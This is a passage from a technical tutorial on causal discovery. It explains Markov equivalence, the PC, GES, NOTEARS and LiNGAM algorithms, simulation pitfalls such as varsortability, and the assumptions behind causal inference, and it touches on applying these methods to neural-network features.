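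So conditioning on more variables isn't always safer. Conditioning on a common cause removes a misleading correlation, but conditioning on a common effect creates one. Researchers can condition on a common effect by accident when they choose which inputs to record. If they keep only the texts that a language model completed correctly, they have conditioned on the model's output, which is downstream of many internal variables. Two features that are unrelated on ordinary text may then correlate in the recording because both contribute to correct answers.

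### Graphs that observation cannot tell apart

The two chains and the fork have identical rows in the table of correlations. They imply the same conditional independences, so they belong to the same Markov equivalence class. Verma and Pearl proved a simple test for this. Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when

1. they have the same adjacencies, meaning that the same pairs of variables are joined by an arrow, in either direction, and
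2. they have the same unshielded colliders, meaning colliders A → C ← B with no arrow between A and B.

The collider has to be unshielded because an arrow between A and B would make them dependent regardless of what we condition on. We would then have no independence to distinguish the collider from the other patterns.

With three variables, the test sorts all 25 possible graphs into 11 classes:

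| Arrows | Graphs | Equivalence classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 3, each with two graphs |
| Two | 12 | 3 colliders, each alone in its class, and 3 classes with two chains and a fork |
| Three | 6 | 1 |

We can fully recover the arrow directions from independences only for the three colliders. If all three variables are directly connected, we learn nothing about direction, because none of the six possible graphs implies any independences.

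This is consistent with the acronym example, where recording the "Digital" feature distinguished a common cause from a chain, because those two graphs have different variables in the middle. The common-cause model has "Digital" in the middle, while the chain has "say _D", which makes "Digital" and "say DAG" independent given "say _D". The adjacencies differ, so the graphs are not equivalent. The recordings can't rule out a fork where "say _D" causes both "Digital" and "say DAG". We would need other knowledge to exclude that, such as which feature comes first in the network.

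To orient an arrow, we need a variable that is related to one end of it and independent of the other, perhaps after conditioning on something else. Measuring more variables isn't enough, because a fourth variable that correlates with the other three, whatever we condition on, adds more arrows with unknown directions.

### Counting parameters

*Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* (2023), a LessWrong forum post by Zack Davis, gives another way to see why observation can favour one graph over another. A Bayesian network is a graph of this kind together with a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents (the variables with arrows pointing into it). Davis works through an invented record of rain, sprinkler use, and wet and slippery pavements, with no season variable.

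Davis builds a graph with a textbook procedure that adds variables in a chosen order. For each new variable, the procedure finds the smallest set of earlier variables that makes the new one independent of the other earlier ones, then draws arrows from that set to the new variable. Arrows therefore run only from earlier variables to later ones. Starting with "wet", he gets a graph in which wet pavements cause rain and sprinkler use, and sprinkler use also causes rain. Starting with "rain" and then "sprinkler", he gets the sensible graph, in which rain and the sprinkler make the pavement wet and a wet pavement is slippery.

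The two networks reproduce exactly the same data, including a 25% probability of rain, but predict different effects from interventions. If somebody keeps the pavement dry with a tarpaulin, the probability of rain stays at 25% in the sensible network but falls to about 3% in the other. Davis concludes that matching the data does not make a Bayesian network causal.

John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, replied that the data still favour the sensible network, because it needs fewer parameters:

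| Variable | Parameters when "wet" comes first | Parameters when "rain" comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | 1 | 4 |
| Sprinkler | 2 | 1 |
| Slippery | 2 | 2 |
| Rain | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 8 |

A variable needs one parameter if it has no parents, two if it has one parent, and four if it has two. If two models fit the data equally well, the one with fewer parameters describes the data more compactly because it takes fewer bits to write down. Wentworth had also tried this on simulated Gaussian data and found that the true structure fairly consistently compressed the data best, apart from ties with equivalent graphs.

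Davis agreed that this follows from a general preference for models that give the shortest description of the data. But the "wet first" network has two backward arrows and one spurious one, and he felt that one extra parameter was a small penalty for a network so wrong.

The penalty looks more significant when we see that the other graph uses its extra parameter to reproduce an independence that the sensible graph implies. Rain and the sprinkler are exactly independent in the data, as the sensible graph requires, because they are the two causes in an unshielded collider. The other graph has an arrow from the sprinkler to rain, so it produces this independence only if its numbers balance. When the sprinkler is on, days with wet pavements contribute 24.5 percentage points to the probability of rain and days with dry pavements contribute 0.5. When it is off, they contribute 22.5 and 2.5. Both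 pairs add up to 25%, but almost any change to one of the numbers would make the totals differ.

Parameter counting therefore uses the same information as the collider test and has the same limits. Markov equivalent graphs over on-off variables have the same number of parameters, so counting can't distinguish them. A chain and a fork, for example, have five each. The graph with the fewest parameters also isn't always right. A collider has six, so if we ignored how well each graph fits the data, we would choose a chain even when the collider was correct.

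The thread on Davis's post also covers how quickly evidence accumulates. A graph that lacks a necessary arrow cannot match the true distribution, so its penalty grows in proportion to the number of samples $n$. A graph with an unnecessary arrow can match it and is penalized only for the extra parameter, by an amount that grows with $\log n$. We can calculate both penalties for the collider C = A + B + noise. Fitting a chain to those data wrongly assumes that A and B are independent given C, which adds a penalty of about 0.21 bits per sample, or roughly 210 bits after 1,000 samples. The penalty for an unnecessary arrow between A and B would be only about 5 bits by then. Missing arrows should therefore be easier to rule out than unnecessary ones, which are the ones that hide colliders.

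In the pavement data, the collider also helps orient the remaining arrow. If slipperiness caused wetness, rain and slipperiness would be separate causes of a wet pavement and therefore independent. But the pavement is slippery on 68% of rainy days and 10% of the others. The arrow must run from wet to slippery, so the sensible graph is the only member of its equivalence class. A commenter described this as one of only two structures that reveal direction, the other being the collider itself. He noted that Davis's example fortunately includes two separate causes of wet pavements, and that in his experience real datasets often lack such a pair.

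### The camping and swimming objection

Another commenter objected that the numbers contain no information about what the variables mean. The same numbers could describe a case where "wet" is replaced by "camping", "sprinkler" by "swimming", "slippery" by "s'mores" and "rain" by "tired". The nine-parameter graph is then the plausible one, because camping leads to swimming and s'mores, and camping and swimming make people tired. The eight-parameter graph implies that being tired and swimming cause camping. Preferring the graph with fewer parameters therefore can't give the right answer both here and in the pavement example.

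The reply was that real data on camping would not have these numbers. Swimming makes people tired, so the two would correlate, and the eight-parameter graph, which makes them independent, would soon fail to fit the data. Renaming the variables only relabels the old data, whereas a different causal process would have produced different data. This seems right to me for this example, though it assumes that the real effects don't happen to cancel out.

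The commenter then asked whether any amount of observation could show that camping causes swimming rather than the reverse. Wentworth answered that it could, given more variables, and the commenter came up with an example. Suppose people swim more on Tuesdays but camp equally often every day. If swimming caused camping, the extra swimming on Tuesdays should produce extra camping. It doesn't, which suggests that camping causes swimming. Swimming would then be a collider, with Tuesday and camping as its two causes.

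The commenter accepted the principle but doubted that it would often work in practice, for three reasons. One is that a misleading variable can be constructed. Suppose 80% of swimmers camp and 40% of other people do. A new variable records whether each person camps, but with the record reversed for a random two thirds of swimmers. The variable is then "yes" for 40% of both swimmers and non-swimmers, so it is independent of swimming, but it still correlates with camping. By the reasoning in the Tuesday example, we would conclude that swimming causes camping, whether or not it does.

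Wentworth replied that the trick works only if the fraction is exactly right, and that choosing it requires already knowing the data. Before seeing the data, we should consider any such precise value improbable, and the more data we have, the more precise the value has to be. He made an exception for systems under selection pressure, which matters for trained networks.

The commenter's other two reasons concern ordinary variables. To test whether lead exposure before birth lowers IQ, we would want something that correlates with low IQ but not with lead. But socioeconomic status affects nearly every candidate, and nobody observes it directly. Many things also all correlate with each other, as healthy foods, exercise and long life do, and adding more such variables never yields the independence we need. Wentworth's answer was to model many variables together, since enough of them might let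 us estimate socioeconomic status closely enough to condition on it. The commenter accepted this in theory but doubted that anyone could do it, and asked for a published example on a question of real interest.

Natural variables can also be misleading. Suppose somebody camps every 4th of July at a spot with no lake. The date makes swimming more likely by making camping more likely, but it also makes swimming less likely through the choice of spot. If these effects cancel, the date correlates with camping but not with swimming, which wrongly suggests that swimming causes camping. More data of the same kind would only strengthen this mistake. The faithfulness assumption rules out such cancellations.

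### When is a correlation zero?

All of these inferences require deciding that some correlation is zero, but a correlation measured in finite data is almost never exactly zero. In the invented survey of weight, exercise and internet use, the conclusion that exercise doesn't affect weight depends on weight and internet use being independent. The internet site in question is used by 13.85% of people in one weight group and 14.12% in the other. With 422,742 people in the survey, a conventional significance test at the 5% level would reject independence, and the collider would no longer be inferred. Using description length instead, we would accept independence, because an arrow between the two variables would improve the fit by about 3 bits but add about 9 bits to the description of the model.

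Weak effects make it harder to tell a collider from a chain. As a commenter on Davis's post pointed out, this requires distinguishing a correlation of 0 from the product of the two correlations along the chain. When those are 0.577 each, the product is 0.333, and about 36 samples put it two standard errors from zero. When they are 0.1 each, the product is 0.01, and the same confidence requires about 40,000 samples. Researchers can easily record that many activations, but a larger sample doesn't remove the other problems he listed: a model of the wrong form, unobserved confounders and measurement error. Any of these can produce a false correlation of 0.01.

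## Algorithms that turn many correlations into a graph

There are only 25 acyclic graphs on three variables, so we can compare each one with the data by hand. There are 543 on four variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten. A computer that checked a billion graphs a second would need about 130 years to check all the graphs on ten variables. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018) point out in *DAGs with NO TEARS* that finding the best-scoring graph is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Practical algorithms therefore have to find a good graph without checking most of the candidates.

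### The PC algorithm on four variables

The oldest approach still in wide use is the PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour developed and which carries their first initials. It starts by connecting everything to everything, then removes edges that the data contradict. Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, break it into three steps:

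1. Draw an undirected edge between every pair of variables. Delete the edge between X and Y if they are independent given some set of other variables. Try the empty set first, then single variables, then pairs, and so on, and write down the set that separated X from Y.
2. Find every triple X – Z – Y in which X and Y have no edge between them. If Z is not in the set that separated X from Y, make Z a collider: X → Z ← Y.
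3. Orient any remaining edge for which one of the two directions would create a cycle or a new unshielded collider.

We can run this on the collider from the previous section with one more variable, D, downstream of C:

$$A := N_A, \quad B := N_B, \quad C := A + B + N_C, \quad D := C + N_D,$$

where all four noise terms are independent with variance 1. C then has variance 3 and D has variance 4. Suppose we have so much data that the measured correlations are exact. PC starts with all six possible edges and computes these correlations and partial correlations:

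| Edge | Given nothing | Given one variable | Given two variables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A – B | 0 | | | Deleted |
| A – C | 0.577 | 0.707 (B), 0.333 (D) | 0.5 (B and D) | Kept |
| A – D | 0.5 | 0 (C) | | Deleted |
| B – C | 0.577 | 0.707 (A), 0.333 (D) | 0.5 (A and D) | Kept |
| B – D | 0.5 | 0 (C) | | Deleted |
| C – D | 0.866 | 0.816 (A), 0.816 (B) | 0.707 (A and B) | Kept |

The first round removes A – B, with the empty set as the separating set. A – D survives that round because A affects D through C. The second round removes it, because the A – D correlation (0.5) equals the product of the A – C and C – D correlations (0.577 and 0.866), which makes the partial correlation given C zero. The second round also removes B – D for the same reason. The remaining edges are A – C, B – C and C – D, and no variable has enough neighbours left for a test that conditions on three variables.

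The next step is to direct the edges. A and B have no edge between them, both have an edge to C, and C was not needed to separate them, so C is a collider and we draw A → C ← B. Only C – D is still undirected. A and D also have no edge between them, but C did separate them, so C is not a collider on the path A – C – D. An arrow from D to C would make it one, and A and D would then be independent, but their correlation is 0.5. The arrow must therefore be C → D.

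PC has recovered all three arrows and eliminated the other 542 graphs, although none of its tests measured direction. If we had not recorded B, we would have found A – C – D and had no way to orient either edge. In general, some edges stay undirected, and the output represents an equivalence class instead of a single graph.

PC needed 17 different tests here. Testing every pair given every possible set would have taken only 24, but with 100 variables it would take more than 10³³. PC avoids this because two variables with no arrow between them are always independent given the direct causes of one of them. As long as no test has given a wrong result, those direct causes are among that variable's current neighbours, so PC only has to condition on sets of neighbours. If no conditioning set has more than $q$ variables, the number of tests among $p$ variables grows at worst like $p^{q+2}$. This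 is feasible only if the graph is sparse, meaning that each variable has few direct causes.

### PC on real data

Colombo and Maathuis restate the theorem that PC finds exactly the right equivalence class if faithfulness and causal sufficiency hold and every test gives the right answer. With a finite sample, some tests won't. For Gaussian data, *High dimensional sparse covariance estimation via directed acyclic graphs* (2009) gives the usual rule, which is to delete the edge if

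$$\sqrt{n - |S| - 3}\;\left|\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+r}{1-r}\right| \le \Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha/2),$$

where $r$ is the estimated partial correlation given the set $S$, $n$ is the number of samples, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and α is a significance level that the researcher picks. With 1,000 samples, one conditioning variable and α = 0.01, PC treats any partial correlation between about −0.08 and 0.08 as zero. With a million samples, the cutoff is about 0.0026. Note that PC deletes an edge whenever the test fails to find a dependence, which isn't the same as showing that there is none.

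Mistakes also spread, because a wrongly deleted edge changes the sets of neighbours used in later tests. The result can therefore depend on the order in which the variables are listed. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the activity of 5,361 genes in only 63 yeast cultures, using 25 random orderings. Each run produced about 5,000 edges. About 1,500 of them appeared under every ordering, but about 2,000 appeared under half of the orderings or fewer. They propose modified versions of PC that remove some or all of this dependence. FCI, an extension of PC that allows for hidden common causes, begins with the same steps and so has the same problem.

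The yeast data are valuable because biologists had also deleted 234 yeast genes one at a time and measured how the others changed. *Applied Multivariate Statistics*, a set of lecture slides by Kalisch (2012), describes an attempt to predict these changes from the 63 undisturbed cultures. The researchers ran PC, calculated each gene's effect on each other gene under every graph in the equivalence class, and ranked the effects by their smallest absolute value across those graphs. Of the 1,000 effects ranked highest, about 400 were among the largest 10% in the deletion experiments. Random guessing would get 100. Lasso, a regression method that picks out a few good predictors and ignores causal structure, got about 130.

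I find this impressive for 63 observations. But when Colombo and Maathuis repeated the analysis with their 25 orderings, the published result fell between those of some orderings that did much better and others that did no better than guessing.

### Scoring whole graphs

Score-based methods give each graph a number for how well it explains the data and then search for the graph with the best number. The most common score is the Bayesian information criterion:

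$$\text{BIC}(G) = -2 \log \hat L(G) + k \log n.$$

$\hat L(G)$ is the highest likelihood that graph $G$ can give the data under any choice of its parameters, $k$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of samples. A lower score is better. Arrows that help predict a variable lower the score through the likelihood term, while the other term adds $\log n$ for each parameter. The score equals the description length from the previous section up to a factor of two.

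For linear Gaussian models, the score has a simple form. Regress each variable on its parents, and let $\hat\sigma_j^2$ be the variance of variable $j$ that remains unexplained. Then, apart from a constant,

$$\text{BIC}(G) = n \sum_j \log \hat\sigma_j^2 + k \log n.$$

Here are the scores for the true graph on A, B, C and D and three alternatives, with 1,000 samples. The variances are theoretical values, and $k$ counts only arrows, since every graph has the same number of other parameters.

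| Graph | Fit term | Penalty | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True graph: A → C ← B, C → D | 0 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Extra arrow A → D | About −1 | 27.6 | About 27 |
| C → D reversed | 693 | 20.7 | 714 |
| C → D missing | 1,386 | 13.8 | 1,400 |

Leaving out the arrow into D worsens the score a lot because D's unexplained variance rises from 1 to 4. Reversing the arrow worsens it half as much. D then has no parents, so its whole variance of 4 is unexplained, but it helps explain C, whose unexplained variance falls from 1 to 0.5. An unnecessary arrow worsens the score by only about 6, so unnecessary arrows are again harder to rule out than missing ones.

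Markov equivalent graphs always get the same BIC in this setting, so greedy equivalence search (GES) searches over equivalence classes. It starts with no arrows. At each step, it considers every graph in the current class and adds the one arrow that lowers the score most. When no addition lowers the score, it deletes arrows until no deletion lowers it further.

On our four variables, GES first connects C and D, which improves the fit term by 1,386. Then it connects A and C (or B and C, which is just as good) for another 405, giving the undirected class A – C – D. Adding B as another non-collider neighbour of C would also gain 405, but drawing A → C ← B gains 693, because once A has accounted for part of C, B explains a larger share of what is left. GES therefore chooses the collider, which fixes the direction of all three arrows. There is nothing to delete, so the search ends at the true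 graph after considering a few dozen candidates.

Zheng and colleagues note that, under certain assumptions, GES finds the best graph in the limit of infinite data, but with finite samples it can stop at a graph that isn't the best. Its deletion phase can remove edges that it added early and that later turn out to be redundant, such as an A – D edge added before C's role was clear.

### Replacing the search with calculus

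PC and GES both change one edge at a time. In 2018 Zheng and colleagues introduced NOTEARS, which adjusts every possible arrow at once using gradient descent, much as one trains a neural network. It assumes a linear model,

$$X = W^\top X + \varepsilon,$$

where $X$ is the list of $d$ variables, ε is the noise and the entry $w_{ij}$ of the matrix $W$ is the strength of the arrow from variable $i$ to variable $j$. In our example, the entries for A → C, B → C and C → D are 1 and all the others are 0. NOTEARS looks for the matrix that minimizes

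$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert \mathbf{X} - \mathbf{X}W \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|,$$

where $\mathbf{X}$ is the table of recorded data. The left-hand term is the squared error from predicting each variable from its parents. The other term, called an ℓ1 penalty, charges for the absolute size of every arrow and pushes weak ones to exactly zero.

Without a further condition, this would produce cycles, since two correlated variables each help to predict the other. "No cycles" sounds like a yes-or-no property that gradients can't handle. Zheng and colleagues found a smooth function that is zero exactly when $W$ has no cycles:

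$$h(W) = \text{tr}\left(e^{W \circ W}\right) - d.$$

To see why it works, start with $S = W \circ W$, the matrix with every entry of $W$ squared. Squaring makes all entries zero or positive, so that nothing can cancel. The matrix exponential is the sum

$$e^S = I + S + \frac{S^2}{2!} + \frac{S^3}{3!} + \cdots$$

The $i$-th diagonal entry of $S^k$ adds up all $k$-arrow routes from variable $i$ back to itself, each weighted by the product of the entries of $S$ along it. The trace adds up these diagonal entries. The formula subtracts the $d$ that the identity matrix $I$ contributes to the trace, so $h(W)$ is a weighted total of all routes that return to their starting variable. Every term is zero or positive, so the total is zero only if the graph has no cycles.

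For two variables with arrows of strength $a$ and $b$ running in opposite directions between them, the formula gives $h = 2\cosh(ab) - 2$. This is 1.09 when both strengths are 1, about 0.01 when one of them falls to 0.1, and 0 only when at least one of them is 0. A gradient can therefore guide the search towards breaking the cycle. NOTEARS raises the penalty on $h$ until $h$ is nearly 0, then deletes any weights below a threshold.

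Zheng and colleagues tested NOTEARS on simulated graphs with up to 100 variables. It did much better than a fast version of GES on densely connected graphs. Finding the best-scoring graph is still NP-hard, and gradient descent can end in a local optimum. On graphs of 10 variables, however, the scores were close to the best possible.

Neither method did well on real measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules in immune cells. The standard way to count errors is the structural Hamming distance, the number of edges one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn a method's graph into the reference graph. Both methods scored 22, which is worse than the 20 that a graph with no edges would have scored, since the reference graph has 20 edges.

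### How simulated data can give away the answer

*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) traced much of NOTEARS's success on simulated data to the scale of the variables. In the usual simulations, each variable is a sum of its causes plus independent noise, so variance tends to increase from causes to effects. The least-squares loss in NOTEARS tends to favor graphs whose edges point from lower-variance to higher-variance variables, which in these simulations is often the causal direction.

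For example, let A have variance 1 and let B := A + N, where N also has variance 1. B then has variance 2. The squared error of a two-variable graph is the variance of the cause plus the unexplained variance of the effect:

| Units | Error of A → B | Error of B → A | Preferred graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | A → B |
| A multiplied by 10 | 100 + 1 = 101 | 2 + 50 = 52 | B → A |
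| Both rescaled to variance 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Neither |

The preferred direction flips if we record A in millimetres instead of centimetres. With A in centimetres, the answer is right only because this simulation gives the two noise terms equal variances. Least squares can identify the graph when the variances are equal, but a researcher would have to know in advance that they are.

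Reisach and colleagues define varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, with ties counting half. In their simulations, it averaged above 0.94. They wrote a deliberately crude method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it, and it matched NOTEARS. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS performed far worse. In the protein data, varsortability was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

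In the Gaussian case, PC, and GES with a BIC score, depend only on correlations, so rescaling the variables doesn't affect them. Rescaling would affect a NOTEARS analysis of a neural network, where the scale of an activation is partly arbitrary. If a unit outputs $\max(0, z)$, we can double its activation by doubling its incoming weights and bias, then halve its outgoing weights so that the network still computes the same function.

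Rescaling doesn't remove every clue to causal direction, either. In a simulated chain where each variable is the previous one plus noise of variance 1, the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82, 0.87 and so on, rising in the causal direction. Reisach and colleagues show that this pattern can be used to orient a chain correctly more often than chance, even though the chain and its reversal are Markov equivalent. The clue comes from drawing all the weights and noise terms from the same distribution, and real systems need not follow that pattern. High scores on simulated data are therefore fairly weak evidence about performance elsewhere.

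### Finding direction in the shape of the noise

The methods described so far cannot determine which of two variables is the cause from data on those two alone. We can sometimes do so if we assume more about the equations that relate them and use more than their correlation.

Suppose X and N are independent, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y := X + N. This gives four equally likely cases. The best linear prediction of Y from X is X, and that of X from Y is Y/2. The last two columns of the table show what remains after subtracting these predictions.

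| X | N | Y | Y − X | X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

In the causal direction, the remainder Y − X is N, which is independent of X. In the other direction, the remainder is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when Y is 0. Regression guarantees that this remainder is uncorrelated with Y, but it still depends on Y. So a linear model in which Y causes X cannot have independent noise, and if one variable causes the other, X must be the cause. If X and N were Gaussian, the remainder would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and we could not tell which variable was the cause.

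LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) extends this to many variables. One version, DirectLiNGAM, looks for a variable that is independent of the errors left when it is used to predict each of the others. The algorithm puts that variable first in the causal order, subtracts its influence from the rest, and repeats. According to Reisach and colleagues, Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that the full graph, including the direction of every arrow, can be recovered if the equations are linear, the noise is not Gaussian, faithfulness holds, and there are no hidden common causes. DirectLiNGAM doesn't depend on the variables' scale.

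Curved relationships can play the same role as non-Gaussian noise. In an additive-noise model, each variable is some function of its parents plus independent noise:

$$X_j = f_j(\text{parents of } X_j) + N_j.$$

Let X range from −2 to 2 and let Y := X² + N, where N is a little Gaussian noise. At every value of X, the values of Y scatter around X² by the same amount. In the other direction, X is close to 0 when Y is near 0, but close to either 2 or −2 when Y is near 4. Any curve that predicts X from Y leaves a scatter that depends on Y, so a model with independent additive noise fits only from X to Y. *Mapping and Advancing the Scalability–Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (Suhr, Xu and Vreeken, 2026) explains that such models generally fit in only one direction, except in a few known cases, chiefly the linear Gaussian one.

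These methods orient arrows that PC has to leave open, but they replace one kind of assumption with another. If the noise multiplies the effect instead of adding to it, or if a hidden variable drives both X and Y, the better-fitting direction may be meaningless. The difference in fit between the two directions is also harder to detect than a correlation, and detecting it takes a lot of data when the noise is nearly Gaussian and the curve nearly straight.

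### How many variables the algorithms can handle

The classic algorithms slow down quickly as the number of variables grows. In *Relaxed Sparsest-Permutation Formulation for Causal Discovery at Scale*, Oh, Oh and Park (2026) ran several of them with a 30-minute limit on simulated linear data in which each variable had at most five parents. NOTEARS finished only with 100 variables, GES with up to 400 and PC with up to 800. These limits depend on the software and the graph. Ramsey and colleagues titled their 2016 paper on a fast version of GES *A million variables and more*. Greedy methods of this kind stay efficient as long as each variable has only a few parents.

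Flexible nonlinear relationships are harder, because each independence test may require training a model. Amin and Wilson (2024), in *Scalable and Flexible Causal Discovery with an Efficient Test for Adjacency*, reached 1,000 variables with a method called DAT-Graph. Like PC, it asks whether any set of other variables makes X and Y independent, but it doesn't try the sets one by one. It mixes each other variable $Z_m$ with random noise $N_m$:

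$$\tilde Z_m = \psi_m Z_m + (1 - \psi_m) N_m.$$

At $\psi_m = 1$ the variable is fully visible, and at $\psi_m = 0$ it is hidden. One neural network predicts X from these mixtures, and a second one also uses Y. Gradient descent then adjusts the $\psi_m$ to minimize how much Y improves the prediction. If the improvement falls to about zero, X and Y have no direct connection, and the variables that remain visible form the separating set. Amin and Wilson prove that this continuous version of the question has the same answer as the original if the noise has heavy enough tails. They also prove that the original question is NP-hard even for Gaussian data, so the optimization can sometimes miss a separating set and leave in a false edge.

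On 1,000 variables, DAT-Graph took about four and a half hours, while SDCD, a gradient-based method that descends from NOTEARS, took about 25 minutes. DAT-Graph was better at finding which variables are connected and SDCD was better at orienting the connections, so Amin and Wilson combined them. On sparse graphs of 200 variables, SDCD averaged 112 errors, DAT-Graph 45, and the combination 29.

Three methods from 2026 have matched or passed that size. *CauScale* (2026) describes a neural network trained on simulated datasets with known graphs of up to 500 variables. Given a new dataset of up to 1,000 variables, the network outputs a graph in one pass. It is very fast, but it may fail on data unlike its training simulations. When Suhr and colleagues tested it, its accuracy fell as they gave it more samples, possibly for this reason.

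Suhr and colleagues' method, SPADE, searches for the best-scoring additive-noise model using a BIC-type score. The slow part of such a search is fitting a curve for every candidate set of parents. These fits all use the same sums of products, so SPADE computes the sums once at the start and reuses them. With 800 variables, SPADE took 99 seconds, while the method whose search procedure it borrows took 12.5 hours. With 1,600 variables and 2,500 samples, SPADE took minutes.

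Oh and colleagues went further by returning to linear models. Their method, SCOPE, begins with the inverse of the covariance matrix, in which a zero normally means that two variables are independent given all the others. SCOPE allows arrows only where this matrix is nonzero, puts the variables in a plausible order and removes the arrows that don't help. It handled 10,000 variables within the 30-minute limit, not counting the time to estimate the inverse matrix.

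| Method | Relationships | Largest graph reported | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | Linear | 100 | Under 30 minutes | Oh and colleagues |
| GES | Linear | 400 | Under 30 minutes | Oh and colleagues |
| PC | Linear | 800 | Under 30 minutes | Oh and colleagues |
| DAT-Graph | Nonlinear | 1,000 | About 4.5 hours | Amin and Wilson |
| SPADE | Nonlinear, additive noise | 1,600 | Minutes | Suhr and colleagues |
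| SCOPE | Linear | 10,000 (simulated); 16,325 (genes) | Under 30 minutes; about 2 hours | Oh and colleagues |

Accuracy is a bigger concern than speed. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of reported edges that are correct with the share of true edges found, and equals 1 for a perfect graph. SCOPE scored about 0.5 with 10,000 simulated variables. When Oh and colleagues gave it the correct causal order, it scored about 0.9, so most of the difficulty was in finding the order. SPADE averaged 0.75 on simulated graphs of 20 and 50 variables, where the variables' scales revealed nothing about the graph. On the Causal Chamber, a physical apparatus with a known causal structure, SPADE scored 0.50, the highest of the methods compared, with SDCD at 0.49 and CauScale at 0.27.

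The 16,325 genes in the table come from 599 breast cancer samples. Oh and colleagues compared SCOPE's arrows with a database of genes that regulate other genes. When an arrow joined a pair in the database, it pointed the right way about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. PC and GES, which they had to run on random subsets of the genes, were right about 54% of the time.

Language models contain far more candidate variables than any of these datasets. The smallest transcoder in *Circuit Tracing* had 300,000 features, which form 45 billion pairs. The number of scores that SPADE computes grows with the cube of the number of variables, so going from 1,600 variables to 300,000 would require about 6.6 million times as many scores, and a run that took minutes would take decades.

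## The assumptions, and what follows when each fails

The PC algorithm returns a graph even when the data violate its assumptions, and the wrong graph can fit the data perfectly. More data often doesn't help. The errors are fairly predictable, though, because each violated assumption tends to produce its own kind of error.

### Why data alone are not enough

It would be convenient to have a method that needed no assumptions. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that there isn't one. They sort statements about a system into three layers:

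- Layer 1 covers observed probabilities, such as $P(Y \mid X)$.
- Layer 2 adds the results of interventions, such as $P(Y \mid do(X))$.
- Layer 3 adds counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have survived without it.

A higher layer collapses to a lower one, for a given structural causal model, if every model over the same variables that agrees with it on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one. The causal hierarchy theorem is that the models in which any collapse occurs have Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure is the standard mathematical notion of volume, applied here to a suitable encoding of the models that treats those agreeing on all three layers as one. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would therefore have probability 0 of a collapse.

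Layer 2 never collapses to Layer 1. For every model, another produces the same observational data but responds differently to some intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two variables, X and Y, that depend on two fair coins. In the first model, X is on if the first coin lands heads, Y is on if the second does, and X has no effect on Y. In the second model, X is on if the coins match. Y is on if the first coin lands heads, or if X is on while the first coin lands tails and the second lands heads. That last combination never occurs without intervention, because X is otherwise off whenever the coins differ.

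In both models, all four combinations of X and Y are equally common. But forcing X on keeps the probability that Y is on at 50% in the first model and raises it to 75% in the second.

The theorem compares each model with all possible rivals, including those with hidden common causes, and assumptions exclude some of these rivals. Assuming causal sufficiency would exclude the second coin model, because each unrecorded coin affects both variables. Assuming faithfulness would also exclude it, because X affects Y although the two are independent. Bareinboim and colleagues note that assumptions like faithfulness often let researchers discover parts of the causal graph from observational data. They also show that if the noise terms are independent and we know the graph, observational data determine the result of every intervention. The theorem therefore rules out causal conclusions only when they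 are drawn from data without assumptions.

### The causal Markov condition

Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, define the causal Markov condition as the assumption that every variable is independent of its non-effects, given its direct causes. This is what lets us read independences off a graph by d-separation. It also splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable:

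$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{parents of } v_i).$$

To predict the effect of an intervention, we delete the factor for the variable we set and substitute that variable's new value into the remaining factors. For the chain Z → X → Y, the factors are $P(z)$, $P(x \mid z)$ and $P(y \mid x)$. Setting X removes $P(x \mid z)$, so Z keeps its usual distribution and Y follows $P(y \mid x)$ at the new value of X.

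The condition holds whenever the graph has no cycles and the noise terms are independent. It can fail when the variables overlap. Another example from Bareinboim and colleagues involves rolling two dice and recording only their sum and difference. Neither affects the other, so the graph over them should have no arrow. But the difference is zero in one sixth of all rolls, and always zero when the sum is 2. A good enough independence test would detect this dependence, and PC would draw an edge between two summaries of the same dice.

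We could also describe the dice as hidden common causes, and in practice it is often hard to tell which assumption has failed. The distinction matters because the remedy depends on it. If two variables overlap by definition, the remedy is to choose different variables, since it makes little sense to ask what happens to the difference if we change the sum and leave everything else alone.

### Causal sufficiency and hidden causes

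Causal sufficiency is the assumption that every common cause of the measured variables is also measured. It allows us to treat an association we can't otherwise explain as a direct causal link. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) describes violations as inevitable because we can't always observe every variable in the real world.

A hidden cause can do more damage than adding an undirected edge. Suppose H is hidden and we record W, X and Y, where

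$$X := W + H + N_X, \quad Y := H + N_Y,$$

and W, H and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. X and Y don't affect each other. They correlate at 0.41, and at 0.5 given W, so PC keeps the edge between them. W and Y are uncorrelated, so PC makes X a collider and returns W → X ← Y. The second arrow is false, and it looks just as certain as the first. A researcher who forced Y to change would see no effect on X.

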